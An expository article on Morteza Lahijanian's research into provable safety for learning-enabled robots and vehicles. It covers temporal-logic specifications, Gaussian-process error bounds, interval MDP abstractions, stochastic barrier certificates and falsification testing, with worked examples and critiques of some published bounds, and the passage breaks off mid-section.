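# Morteza Lahijanian on guaranteeing the safety of autonomous systems that learn

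## What does Lahijanian say about autonomous systems that learn, and why is testing not enough for him?

Morteza Lahijanian is an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder who works on proving that robots, aircraft and vehicles will behave safely, including those that have learned part of their behaviour from data. According to the biography for his 2021 seminar, *Towards Assured, Reliable, and Interactive Autonomy*, he studied bioengineering at Berkeley, earned a doctorate in systems and control theory at Boston University in 2013, and worked in the computer science departments at Rice and Oxford before joining Boulder's aerospace department in 2018. He directs Boulder's Assured, Reliable, and Interactive Autonomous (ARIA) Systems group, which had nine doctoral students at the end of 2021 (CU Boulder, *Research In Focus*). The university's regents approved his tenure as associate professor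 in June 2025 (CU Connections, *Tenure list*, 2025). His CU Boulder faculty page gives "safety and soundness" as the main theme of his work and lists "Safe AI" first among his keywords.

Lahijanian's position is roughly that a machine whose mistakes can hurt people should come with a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour. He thinks such guarantees get harder to provide as machines grow more complex and take on AI components, but that combining formal methods with control theory and machine learning can still provide them. He has set this out in short texts: abstracts of talks, two posters with colleagues, the introductions of joint papers, and an interview with a university reporter.

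### Learned parts and proofs

An autonomous system repeats a loop in which sensors read the surroundings, a controller turns the readings into commands, and the machine moves. Engineers traditionally worked out the controller from the physics of the machine. Many now train a neural network instead, because a network can take in camera images directly and can control machines too complex for a hand-designed controller, such as snake robots and dexterous hands. A learning-enabled system has at least one part that was trained on data. That part may be the controller, the perception software that picks out a pedestrian, or the model that predicts where a vehicle will be a second after it brakes.

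In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) describe two common methods for training controllers. In reinforcement learning, the controller improves by trial and error until its behaviour appears to settle. In imitation learning, it copies demonstrations by a person or an older controller. Neither method, they write, generally guarantees that the controller will do what its makers wanted, and unexpected behaviour occurs in edge cases.

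Formal methods are the proposed remedy. Kress-Gazit (2026), in *Formal Methods for Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, defines them as mathematical techniques for describing systems, capturing requirements and providing guarantees. (She is a roboticist who wrote a 2018 review of the subject with Lahijanian.) The requirement takes the form of a specification, a statement precise enough for a computer to check. Lahijanian and two colleagues use this one as their example on a research poster:

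$$\varphi \equiv G(\neg O) \wedge F(D_1) \wedge F(D_2)$$

$G$ stands for "at every moment from now on" and $F$ for "at some moment from now on". The robot must never enter the obstacle region $O$, and it must eventually reach both destinations, $D_1$ and $D_2$. The formula sets no order or deadline, so a robot that visited $D_2$ first and took a week would still comply. Requiring a particular order or a deadline would take a stricter formula.

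Verification tries to prove that a finished system meets a specification. Synthesis uses the specification and a model of the machine to compute a controller, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification. Lahijanian usually calls synthesis "correct-by-construction", a term that appears in nearly every description of his work. Both are formal methods, whose aims differ from those of mainstream AI research. Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, the report of a 2024 seminar, that AI research focuses primarily on effectiveness and efficiency, and formal methods on reliability and safety.

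Proofs of this kind are about a model, a mathematical description of how the machine moves and what can disturb it. According to a summary of the federally funded project behind the posters, on the research hub CPS-VO, most existing verification and synthesis methods need a model, but in many applications nobody has one, or the one they have is too complicated for the available techniques. Learning from data can fill the gap, but commands computed from data introduce uncertainty, and researchers do not yet understand well how that uncertainty affects the system's behaviour.

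### What he has said, from 2020 to 2024

The earliest of these texts, CU Boulder's *Beyond mundane*, is a university profile from February 2020. Lahijanian's quoted remarks in it are mostly about people and robots working together, and none is about proof. His example is an autonomous submarine that watches a human operator study a school of fish and gradually takes over tasks such as avoiding the seabed. He chose the setting because communication and sensors work badly under water, "resulting in a highly uncertain environment". The submarine would be learning what its operator wants, which is part of its own specification.

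By September 2021, Lahijanian was focusing on guarantees. In the abstract for his Boulder seminar, also used for a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, he writes that AI components are giving autonomous systems more abilities as the systems take on more safety-critical roles. The more complex they become, he says, "the more impossible it becomes to provide safety guarantees" for their decisions. He writes that formal methods combined with control theory and machine learning "can form powerful tools to address this problem". His evidence was a framework for correct-by-construction control that learns how the machine moves using Gaussian process regression, a technique that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

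The posters are joint work with Eric Frew, an aerospace engineer at Boulder, and Majid Zamani, a computer scientist there. The slogan in Frew, Lahijanian and Zamani's *Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis using Gaussian Process Transfer Learning* (2021) is that machine learning is "powerful, yet fallible" and formal methods are "rigorous, but only as rigorous as the model". Lahijanian, Frew and Zamani's March 2024 version, *Formal Methods and Machine Learning for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, keeps the first half but describes formal methods as "rigorous, yet inflexible".

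The older wording, "only as rigorous as the model", is more informative than "inflexible", which suggests a tool that is awkward to apply, a problem better software might fix. The older wording describes a limit on any proof, because if the model is wrong about the machine, the machine may crash even though the theorem holds. The 2021 poster gives an example in which engineers design a controller for clear air on a calm day and the aircraft then flies its mission in severe weather. The three ask how to transfer the guarantee.

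The 2024 poster also states that a safety-critical autonomous system should guarantee safe behaviour, react to changes in itself and its surroundings, and accomplish its mission. The mission requirement rules out trivial solutions, such as a robot that satisfies $G(\neg O)$ by never leaving its charging station. In the poster, an analysis has three possible results: the system satisfies the specification, violates it, or "may satisfy or violate" it. The third result covers cases where there are too few data to decide, and the plan is to reduce these cases by collecting more data while the system runs.

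Lahijanian's fullest statement under his own name is the abstract of his October 2024 talk, *Safe Autonomy: Are We There Yet?*, which describes the shortcomings of three approaches. Machine learning lets a system adapt to changing surroundings but often lacks the guarantees that safety needs. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a physical system stable, offers robust frameworks but is limited in complex and uncertain settings. Decision-making strategies give high-level guidance but "can struggle to align with real-world constraints". For example, a planner might send a drone around a corner tighter than the drone can turn. Lahijanian argues that formal methods are "a powerful and critical solution" for bridging these gaps.

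That is a stronger claim than the one from 2021, when formal methods were part of a set of tools. The abstract does not answer the title's question with an outright yes or no, but he calls safe operation "a key challenge" that remains, which suggests his answer is "not yet". His view is common among people who combine learning and formal methods. The organisers of the LAFR Workshop, a meeting on the two fields in robotics held in Pittsburgh in September 2026, likewise wrote that reliable deployment requires explicit guarantees.

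### Where testing comes in

Lahijanian does not argue in any of these talks and posters that testing is inadequate. The 2020 profile comes closest, after describing correct-by-construction design, in which engineers build models before they write code: "Testing is still performed, but its role is only to validate the model." Those words are the reporter's, but they may well reflect what he said in the interview, and they fit the method. A proof can show that the controller is safe for every machine that behaves like the model, but only an experiment can settle whether the real machine does. On this account, testing has a narrower role, but the whole proof depends on it.

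Why not simply test the finished machine until everyone is satisfied? A standard piece of statistics shows what that would cost. (The argument is an illustration and is not Lahijanian's.) Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record one time in twenty solves

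$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that the system stays the same throughout. The second assumption is hard to meet for learning-enabled systems, because their makers keep retraining them, and strictly speaking testing has to start over with each new version. Simple simulators can run three million trials easily, but realistic ones take a lot of computation. A simulator is also a model, so the same doubt arises about whether it matches the machine.

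Lahijanian has worked on making tests better. He is second author of the falsification paper, with Khen Elimelech, Lydia Kavraki and Moshe Vardi of Rice University. In falsification, a program repeatedly runs the system in simulation, choosing each scenario to try to make the system break its specification. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it works on a neural network of any size.

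Elimelech and colleagues tried their method on a simulated car that steers by laser scan along a winding track with three round obstacles. They had trained the car's neural network by reinforcement learning until it seemed to have mastered the task. The method starts from one arrangement of obstacles, shifts some of them a little, and reruns the simulation only from the moment the car could have noticed the change. It keeps a branching record of the arrangements tried and mostly continues from those in which the car came closest to a collision, but one step in five explores elsewhere.

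| Search method | Arrangements tried before a crash (average of 20 runs) | Calls to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Best version of the authors' method | 89 | 4,524 |

The best version needed about 60% less computation than random sampling. Random sampling took about 182 arrangements to find a crash, so the car crashes in roughly one arrangement in 180. A tester who stopped after 100 random arrangements would have had about a 58% chance of seeing no crash, even though the controller's training had apparently converged.

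A single crash found by a falsifier disproves the claim that the car is safe, but if the falsifier finds none, the car may still be unsafe. The authors hope to attach probabilistic guarantees to unsuccessful searches in future work.

In the same paper, Lahijanian and his three co-authors also criticise the alternative to testing, which is to synthesise controllers with guarantees. They write that such methods "usually fail to scale beyond simple scenarios" and that the guarantees hold only for the assumed model, which is often simplified. Lahijanian co-wrote two of the three works they cite as examples. He therefore acknowledges the limits of proof as well as those of testing.

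### The Waymo record

The strongest case for relying on experience comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis depend heavily on learned software and have driven further than any test programme could reasonably require. In September 2026 the company reported that, over 271 million miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). This implies about 185 such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

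These figures come from the company that makes the product, but outside research supports them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over some 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Still, only a large error would explain a gap of this size.

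No proof could have produced this result, because the mileage reflects how the entire car performs on streets with real people, including its physical sensors and tyres and anything its designers forgot to model. The mileage also shows whether the car is safer than human drivers, whose safety nobody has proved either. Most passengers and regulators ask for that comparison.

The record gives an average over the driving that the cars happened to do. The institute's results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The human benchmark also differs between cities, so the cars did not necessarily drive worse in San Francisco, but someone planning to launch in a new city could not predict the figure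 there from these results. Rare events are even harder to assess. If a particular kind of disaster had never happened in 271 million miles, the rule of $3/n$, with each mile as a trial, would still put the upper limit on its rate at about one in every 90 million miles.

Crash counts also miss some failures. If a driverless car enters a stretch of road that is closed for construction and drives out again without hitting anything, it adds nothing to the crash statistics, even though it has violated a specification of the form $G(\neg O)$, where $O$ is the closed stretch of road.

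Formal methods might catch such a failure if someone had written that rule down, and if the model included closures that appear overnight and perception software that can misread cones and barriers. Both conditions are hard to meet at present. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, who surveyed ways to guarantee the safety of autonomous systems with learned vision, name two obstacles to verifying the neural networks involved. The networks can have billions of parameters, and they lack formal specifications. A programmer can define "inside region $O$" with a few coordinates, but no one has a comparable formula for "this image shows a closed road".

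## How can a proof cover behaviour that was learned from data?

Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, including Lahijanian, write in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (2022) that guarantees about a learned model "are not applicable to the latent system", meaning the real one, unless someone formally bounds the learning error. They compute a limit on that error and then check the specification against every system within the limit. If the real machine is one of those systems, the proof covers it, even though nobody knows its equations.

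The idea goes back to a conference paper by the same four people, *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020), which dealt only with staying inside a safe region. To their knowledge, theirs was the first verification method based on finite abstractions that did not assume known dynamics. The 2022 version also handles requirements such as "with probability at least 0.95, avoid $O$ until you reach $D$".

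### From data points to a verdict

The method applies to a machine whose state $x$ (its position and speed, say) changes in steps. If the machine takes action $a$ in state $x$, its next state is $f(x,a)$. The function $f$ is unknown, but the engineers have a table of trials that lists, for each trial, a state, an action and a noisy measurement of the next state.

Gaussian process regression estimates $f$ from this table. It uses a kernel $\kappa(x,x')$, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs should be related. The usual choice, the squared exponential kernel, decreases smoothly as the inputs get farther apart. For every $x$, the method returns a best estimate $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, which is small near the data and larger elsewhere.

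Textbooks treat $\sigma$ as a standard deviation, but that assumes $f$ was itself a random draw from the distribution that the kernel describes. Jackson and colleagues instead use a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan that treats $f$ as fixed. In the form quoted by Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $x$ at once,

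$$|\mu(x)-f(x)| \le \beta(\delta)\,\sigma(x), \qquad \beta(\delta)=B+R\sqrt{2(\Gamma+1+\log(1/\delta))}.$$

Here $R$ measures the noise, and $\Gamma$ is an upper limit on how much the data could reveal about $f$. $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $f$, which roughly measures how wiggly $f$ is. Higher confidence (a smaller $\delta$) widens the error band.

The program then divides the state space into cells and works out where $\mu$ sends each cell in one step. Suppose that for one cell this image lies entirely inside a target cell, at least 0.10 from the edge, and that $\sigma$ is at most 0.02. The true next state must be in the target if $\beta(\delta)\le 5$, so the program finds the $\delta$ that makes $\beta$ equal to 5 and records a transition probability between $1-\delta$ and 1. If the state has several coordinates, the program multiplies the confidences for each one. If the image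 lies entirely outside the target, the interval runs from 0 to a small number. If the image straddles the edge, the interval is $[0,1]$, which gives no information.

The result is an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP), a finite model in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds. The bounds account for both the learning error and the error from treating a whole cell as a single state. A model checker, a program that tests finite models against specifications, then finds the worst and best cases over all probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to one.

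In an invented example, the machine starts in one cell and can reach its goal, enter an unsafe region, or stay where it is and try again.

| | Few data | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Reach goal in one step | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| Enter unsafe region | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Stay in the cell | 0 to 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Reach goal eventually | 0.909 to 0.990 | 0.967 to 0.989 |

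If the machine reaches the goal with probability $g$ in one step, enters the unsafe region with probability $u$, and otherwise stays put, its probability of eventually reaching the goal is $g/(g+u)$. With few data, the worst case is $0.80/0.88 = 0.909$, with a 12% chance of staying put at each step, and the best case is $0.95/0.96 = 0.990$. A requirement of 0.95 falls between the two, so the verdict is "undetermined". With more data about the same machine, the worst case rises to $0.88/0.91 = 0.967$ and the cell passes.

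The software does this for every cell and sorts the starting states into yes, no and undetermined. If several actions are available, a "yes" means the machine meets the requirement whichever actions its controller picks.

### What the probability means

In the 2022 paper, the same action from the same state always has the same result, and only the measurements are noisy. If $f$ were known, every transition would have probability 0 or 1. An interval of $[0.97, 1]$ therefore measures confidence in the learned model, not how often the machine will fail to make the transition.

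*Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems* (2021), another paper by Lahijanian, with Jackson, Frew and Laurenti, includes real randomness, such as gusts of wind. It multiplies the probability that the gusts stay within a margin by the confidence that the learning error stays within its own margin. If both are 0.99 on each of two coordinates, the lower bound on the transition probability is $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$.

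Someone running a fleet of drones would want separate figures for the risk from gusts and the doubt about the model. Gusts strike different flights at different times, so a 4% risk from gusts means about four failures in a hundred flights, whereas a 4% doubt about the model in one cell means a 4% chance that the model is wrong there, in which case every flight through that cell may fail. The model checker also counts the same doubt again at every step, so the bounds get looser on long missions, and a hundred steps at 0.99 each leave only 0.37. Reed and colleagues separate the two and report results in the form "99.9% safety probability with 95% confidence".

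### Experiments and computing time

Jackson and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems with two state variables. They required one of these, a linear system, to avoid $O$ until it reached $D$, with probability at least 0.95. With 100 data points, the method already placed some cells in "yes" and some in "no". Both regions grew with 500 and 2,000 points, and the results approached those computed from the true equations, though progress slowed. Even with the true equations, some cells stayed undetermined because they contained both good and bad starting points.

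The nonlinear system took much longer to analyse. With 2,000 data points and 16,384 cells, the run took 91.2 hours on an eight-core machine. Model checking accounts for little of the computing time in such runs. In a smaller test with 1,601 cells, it took 0.2 seconds, while computing the images and error limits took 482 seconds.

The nonlinear run averaged about 20 seconds per cell. Its grid had 128 cells along each side, so adding a third state variable at the same resolution would bring the total to 2.1 million cells, which would take about sixteen months to compute at the same speed. A drone needs six variables for its position and velocity alone. Lahijanian and his co-authors conceded this scaling problem in the falsification paper.

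### Choosing actions as well as checking them

Synthesis needs only a small change to the calculation. The verifier assumes the worst about both the probabilities and the actions, whereas the 2021 method picks the actions itself and assumes the worst about the probabilities:

$$\max_{\text{strategy}}\ \min_{\text{adversary}}\ P(\text{specification holds}).$$

Suppose the machine in the example had a second, faster action whose probability of eventual success was between 0.895 and 0.995. Its best case is better than the original action's, but its worst case is below the original's 0.909, so with little data the program would choose the original action.

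The program also needs memory, because a robot that has to visit both $D_1$ and $D_2$ should act differently after visiting one of them. Jackson and colleagues convert the specification into a small automaton that tracks progress, and pair it with the cells. They also compute how far the chosen strategy could be from the best possible one.

They tried this on a grid of 1,024 cells. For a system with three linear modes and 200 data points per mode, the results closely resembled earlier ones that Lahijanian and others had obtained with full knowledge of the dynamics. For four nonlinear modes with 300 points each, they used the specification from the posters, $G(\neg O) \wedge F(D_1) \wedge F(D_2)$. All the simulated runs they show succeeded except one, which ended in an obstacle. Two of the runs started in undetermined cells. For many cells the possible distance from the best strategy was 1,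 the largest it can be, so the results don't show whether the method's choice there was good.

The 2021 paper also contains a slip in its upper bound on transitions. The formula uses the probability that every coordinate goes outside its margin, when it should use the probability that at least one does. With the 0.99 figures above, it gives an upper bound of 0.0002 on the chance of landing in a cell that the image misses, but the correct bound is about 0.04. The 2022 paper uses the correct form, but the 2021 guarantees would need recomputing.

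### Tighter bounds and finer grids

A correct error bound can still be too loose to use. Reed and colleagues tighten the bounds by assuming that the noise never exceeds a fixed size, which is reasonable for many sensors. They split the error into a part that would remain with perfect measurements and a part due to noise, and bound each separately. On a two-variable linear system, the average error bound fell from 7.53 to 0.57, while the true error was about 0.06. On a five-variable car model, it fell from 22.63 to 5.60.

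They then used these bounds to certify a simulated pendulum for ten steps, using a stochastic barrier function (a formula that gives an upper limit on the chance of leaving a safe region). They report 99.9% safety with 95% confidence, compared with 0% using an earlier bound.

The new probabilistic bound holds with 95% confidence at each point separately, whereas the older theorem covers all points at once. The pendulum certificate combines 1,600 cells, and 95% confidence in each cell does not give 95% confidence in all of them together. The same paper has a deterministic bound that avoids this problem, but on the reported one-step figures it would guarantee only about a 23% probability of safety over ten steps.

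Using smaller cells can also tighten the answers, but it does not always work. In April 2026, Gracia and Lahijanian proved in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that, for a common way of building interval MDPs, the gap between the worst and best case may never close, however fine the grid. They assume a known model, so this difficulty is separate from learning.

For example, suppose a gust pushes a robot into one of two unsafe cells half the time and into one of two goal cells the other half, so the probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. An interval MDP records only that each of the four cells has a probability between 0 and 0.5. The adversary can therefore assign all the probability to the unsafe pair or all of it to the goal pair, which gives bounds of 0 and 1 on reaching the goal. Gracia and Lahijanian show that set-valued MDPs avoid this problem by recording the probability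 of landing in each group of cells. On a temperature-control task, these brought the gap between the bounds below 2% after eight rounds of refinement, while the interval version did not improve.

### The assumption about the norm

The learning guarantee depends on $B$, the limit on the norm of $f$. No finite set of data can supply it, since $f$ could have a spike between two data points, and $B$ is what rules that out. Jackson and colleagues point out that others often choose such constants by rules of thumb. They offer a formula instead, their Proposition 2:

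$$\|f\|_\kappa \le \frac{\sup_x |f(x)|}{\inf_{x,x'} \kappa(x,x')^{1/2}}.$$

The proof has a gap. It needs the matrix $M$ with entries $M_{ij}=c^2\kappa(x_i,x_j)-f(x_i)f(x_j)$ to be positive semidefinite, which means that $\sum_{i,j} b_i b_j M_{ij}$ is never negative for any real numbers $b_i$. But $c$ is chosen so that every entry is at least zero, which does not guarantee this. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ has only positive entries, but $b=(1,-1)$ makes the sum $-2$.

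The formula itself is also false, as a short calculation shows. Take the kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$ on the interval $[-1,1]$ and the function

$$g(x)=(x^4-6x^2+3)\,e^{-x^2/2}.$$

Its largest absolute value is 3, at $x=0$. The smallest value of the kernel is $e^{-2}$, so the formula gives a bound of $3e\approx 8.2$. The kernel equals $\sum_n e_n(x)e_n(y)$, where $e_n(x)=x^n e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{n!}$, and the squared norm of a function is the sum of its squared coefficients in the $e_n$. Since $g=3e_0-6\sqrt2\,e_2+\sqrt{24}\,e_4$, the sum is $9+72+24=105$, and the true norm is $\sqrt{105}\approx 10.2$.

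A larger constant would not fix the formula, because a function's largest absolute value does not limit its norm. The function $g$ is the fourth derivative of $e^{-x^2/2}$. The sixth derivative has a largest absolute value of 15 and a norm of about 102, while the formula's bound is 41, and the mismatch keeps growing for higher derivatives.

In the same expansion, the squared coefficients of the straight line $f(x)=x$ are 1, 1.5, 1.875, 2.19 and so on, and their sum is infinite. "Wiggliness" is only a rough guide to the norm, because a function with a finite norm under this kernel must also stay bounded far from the data, and a line does not. No value of $B$ is therefore large enough for any of the systems in the 2022 experiments. One way to fix this in the linear cases is to add a linear term to the kernel. Another is to approximate $f$ with a function of finite norm and add the difference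 to the error limit.

A third problem may matter more for the published results. In the 2020, 2021 and 2022 papers, the expression for $\beta$ has an extra factor roughly equal to the noise level $R$, which Reed and colleagues leave out when they quote the same theorem. The factor cannot be right, because with noiseless measurements it would make $\beta$ zero, and a handful of data points would then determine $f$ exactly. The noise level in the 2022 experiments was 0.01, so the factor makes the error band about a hundred times too narrow for a given $B$. If the software followed the printed formula, the guarantees for some of the "yes" cells may be unjustified.

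Reed and colleagues assume that a valid $B$ is available, and cite the 2022 technique as one way to get it. For their experiments, they took values of $B$ from a different method, raised them to be cautious, and checked the resulting bounds against simulated data, which makes a bound more believable but cannot prove it. They set $B$ to 10 for the linear system, although that system's norm under the squared exponential kernel is infinite.

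The rest of the 2022 method still works, because the later steps do not depend on where the error limit came from. If every cell has a valid limit, the intervals contain the true transitions and the model checker's result holds for the real machine. Jackson and colleagues note that their abstraction could work with other learning methods that have sound error bounds. Engineers no longer need the machine's equations, but they need to know, from physics or another source, how irregular those equations can be.

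## Can the same be done for neural networks and reinforcement learning?

A Gaussian process gives an uncertainty with every prediction, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of data points. Neural networks can learn from far more data and handle many state variables better, so engineers often prefer them for complicated machines. However, a standard network doesn't indicate how wrong a prediction may be, even for states far from any data. In *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) describe finding formal bounds on that error as an open problem.

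Engineers know every weight in a trained network, so they can prove facts about the network itself. Whether those facts hold for the machine depends on how closely the network matches it. Lahijanian and his co-authors have tried proving facts about the network alone, attaching a Gaussian process to it to estimate its error, and using another program to check its actions without examining the network itself.

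### Stochastic barrier functions

Proofs about the network alone mostly use a stochastic barrier function, a formula $B$ that gives every state a danger score. It must meet four conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} B(x)&\ge 0 &&\text{for every state,}\\ B(x)&\ge 1 &&\text{for unsafe states,}\\ B(x)&\le \eta &&\text{for starting states,}\\ E[B(\text{next state})]&\le B(x)+\beta &&\text{for safe states.}\end{aligned}$$

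The chance of reaching an unsafe state within $N$ steps is then at most $\eta+\beta N$. To see why, suppose each run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average score starts at no more than $\eta$ and rises by at most $\beta$ per step, so after $N$ steps it is at most $\eta+\beta N$. Every stopped run has a score of at least 1 and no run has a negative score, so the probability of stopping cannot exceed the average score.

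For example, suppose a vehicle is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the wind shifts it by a random amount with mean zero and variance 0.0005 (a standard deviation of about 2.2 cm). It starts within 10 cm of the centre, and more than a metre away is unsafe. With $B(x)=x^2$, the starting score is at most $\eta=0.01$, and each step adds exactly $\beta=0.0005$ on average. Over 50 steps, the chance of leaving the lane is at most

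$$0.01+0.0005\times 50=0.035,$$

or 3.5%. Nobody has to simulate the 50 steps. The price is a loose bound, since the true chance is around one in a hundred million. The bound also grows with every step, and after 1,980 steps it reaches 100%.

### Proofs about networks that model machines

In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022), Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues applied barriers to neural network dynamic models, which are trained to predict a machine's next state. They knew of no earlier work that verified the safety of such models. Their program divides the safe states into regions and, within each region, bounds the network's output between two linear functions. It then looks for a fourth-degree polynomial that meets the barrier conditions for any output between those functions. The search uses sum-of-squares optimisation, which ensures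 that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

If the resulting bound is too low, the program adds a correction in the regions where the score rises too fast, pushing the machine towards the state with the lowest score. The team tested ten networks trained on simulated machines, aiming for a safety probability of 0.95. These are some of the results with the finest division into regions:

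| Simulated machine | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Safety bound | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 0.995 | not needed |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 0.492 | 0.951 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 2 × 128 | 0.331 | 0.997 |
| Husky wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 0 | 0.951 |
| Two-link pendulum (Acrobot) | 6 | 1 × 512 | 0.088 | 0.951 |

The linear limits get looser with each layer, so the method works less well on deeper networks. Finer regions tighten the limits, but the cart-and-pole network in the table took almost four hours to verify.

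The uncorrected figures also cover only a single step. For that cart-and-pole network, $\beta$ was 0.666, so the formula gives a bound of 0.33 for one step and no guarantee for two. With the correction, $\beta$ fell to one in a million, so the bound would drop by only 0.001 over a thousand steps. Most of the provable safety of these systems therefore came from the correction.

Mazouz and colleagues treat the network plus some Gaussian noise as the system itself. All these probabilities apply to that model, and a real cart could behave differently. Widening the linear limits by the network's prediction error would extend the proof to the real cart, but that requires a bound on the error, which networks lack.

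### Why barriers are loose, and what replaced them

Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, explain where the looseness comes from. The exact risk follows from working backwards. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one. With more steps left, the risk in a safe state is the average risk of the states that might come next. This method, called dynamic programming, would require a calculation for infinitely many states.

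Barriers and finite abstractions both approximate that calculation. A barrier replaces the final 0-or-1 risk with a smoother function that lies above it, then adds the largest increase found anywhere to the risk estimate for every state, at every step. An abstraction uses the worst risk within each cell, so a dangerous region does not raise the estimate everywhere else.

The two authors compared the methods on a point that moves at random along a line for ten steps and must stay between −1 and 1:

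| Method | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Neural network barrier | 0.802 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 16 | 0.839 |
| Abstraction with 20 cells | 0.751 |
| Abstraction with 100 cells | 0.975 |
| True probability | 0.988 |

More complicated polynomials barely help here, since the barrier $B=x^2$ already gives $1-(0.0625+10\times0.01)=0.8375$. The paper lists 0.001 for polynomials of degree two, so its search must have missed this barrier. The paper also proves that abstractions converge to the true probability as the cells shrink, if the transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state. Convergence does not hold for every interval MDP, since the gap never closes in Gracia and Lahijanian's 2026 result. Barriers have no general guarantee of convergence.

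Polynomial barriers do especially badly around obstacles, because a smooth polynomial that rises to 1 at a small obstacle tends to stay high around it. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each cell its own constant score, which turns the search into a linear optimisation problem. In a two-variable example with two small obstacles, a polynomial of degree 30 guaranteed a safety probability of only 0.075 over ten steps. The piecewise barrier took 69 seconds to compute and guaranteed 0.93, while a neural barrier took an hour to reach the same figure.

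The drawback is that this method again relies on cells. For a quadrotor model with eight variables, even four divisions per variable make 65,536 cells, and the guarantee was 0.50. With 128,000 cells it rose to 0.56, after more than eleven hours of computing. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the method to find a controller and its barrier together, with controls that can take any value in a range.

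A barrier only certifies avoidance, so a robot that never moves can satisfy it. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, certify that a machine reaches its goal and stays safe on the way. Their certificate is a different function for each number of steps remaining, so each step has its own allowance $\beta_i$. The bound subtracts the sum of these allowances, whereas an ordinary barrier subtracts $N$ times the largest one. If ten of fifty steps needed an allowance of 0.0005 and the rest needed none, the total would be 0.005 instead of 0.025. The method can also compute the controller along with the certificate. However, it requires known dynamics in polynomial form, and the optimisation must find more functions.

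### Training the proof along with the controller

Neural networks can also serve as certificates, and they fit complicated shapes better than polynomials do. The usual procedure is to train a network to meet the conditions at sample points and then use a separate program to check them everywhere, but this often fails. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, build the check into the training. Lahijanian is the last of the five authors.

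The value of their certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least 20 in unsafe states, and on average it falls continuously until the machine reaches its goal or becomes unsafe. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and falls on average has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, so the machine reaches its goal safely with probability at least 0.95. During training, the program computes the worst possible violation of each condition in every cell and adds up the violations, and the network is a valid certificate once the total is zero.

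The same training can adjust a neural controller until its safety can be proved. The team did this for a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors forward to switch from hovering to forward flight. With three state variables, the program found a controller and a 95% certificate in about 23 hours. On a standard benchmark with the controls already fixed, certification took 14 seconds for two variables and 32 hours for five. A competing method ran out of memory at three variables.

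To go further, Kong and colleagues drop the cells and check the conditions at a million random states, which took 94 seconds for ten variables. They can then be nearly certain that the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of the state space. In ten dimensions, a box with 0.013% of the volume can still be 41% as wide as the whole space in every direction. The paper's safety probability of over 0.9999 holds only if the conditions are also met in the leftover region, and the authors accept that this guarantee is weaker.

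The equations of motion are known in all of this work on the XV-15 and the benchmarks. The proof covers a learned controller flying a known aircraft, but it does not solve the problem of learned dynamics.

### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning restores an error estimate by feeding a network's output into a Gaussian process. A deep kernel passes two states through a trained network $g$ before comparing them with an ordinary kernel:

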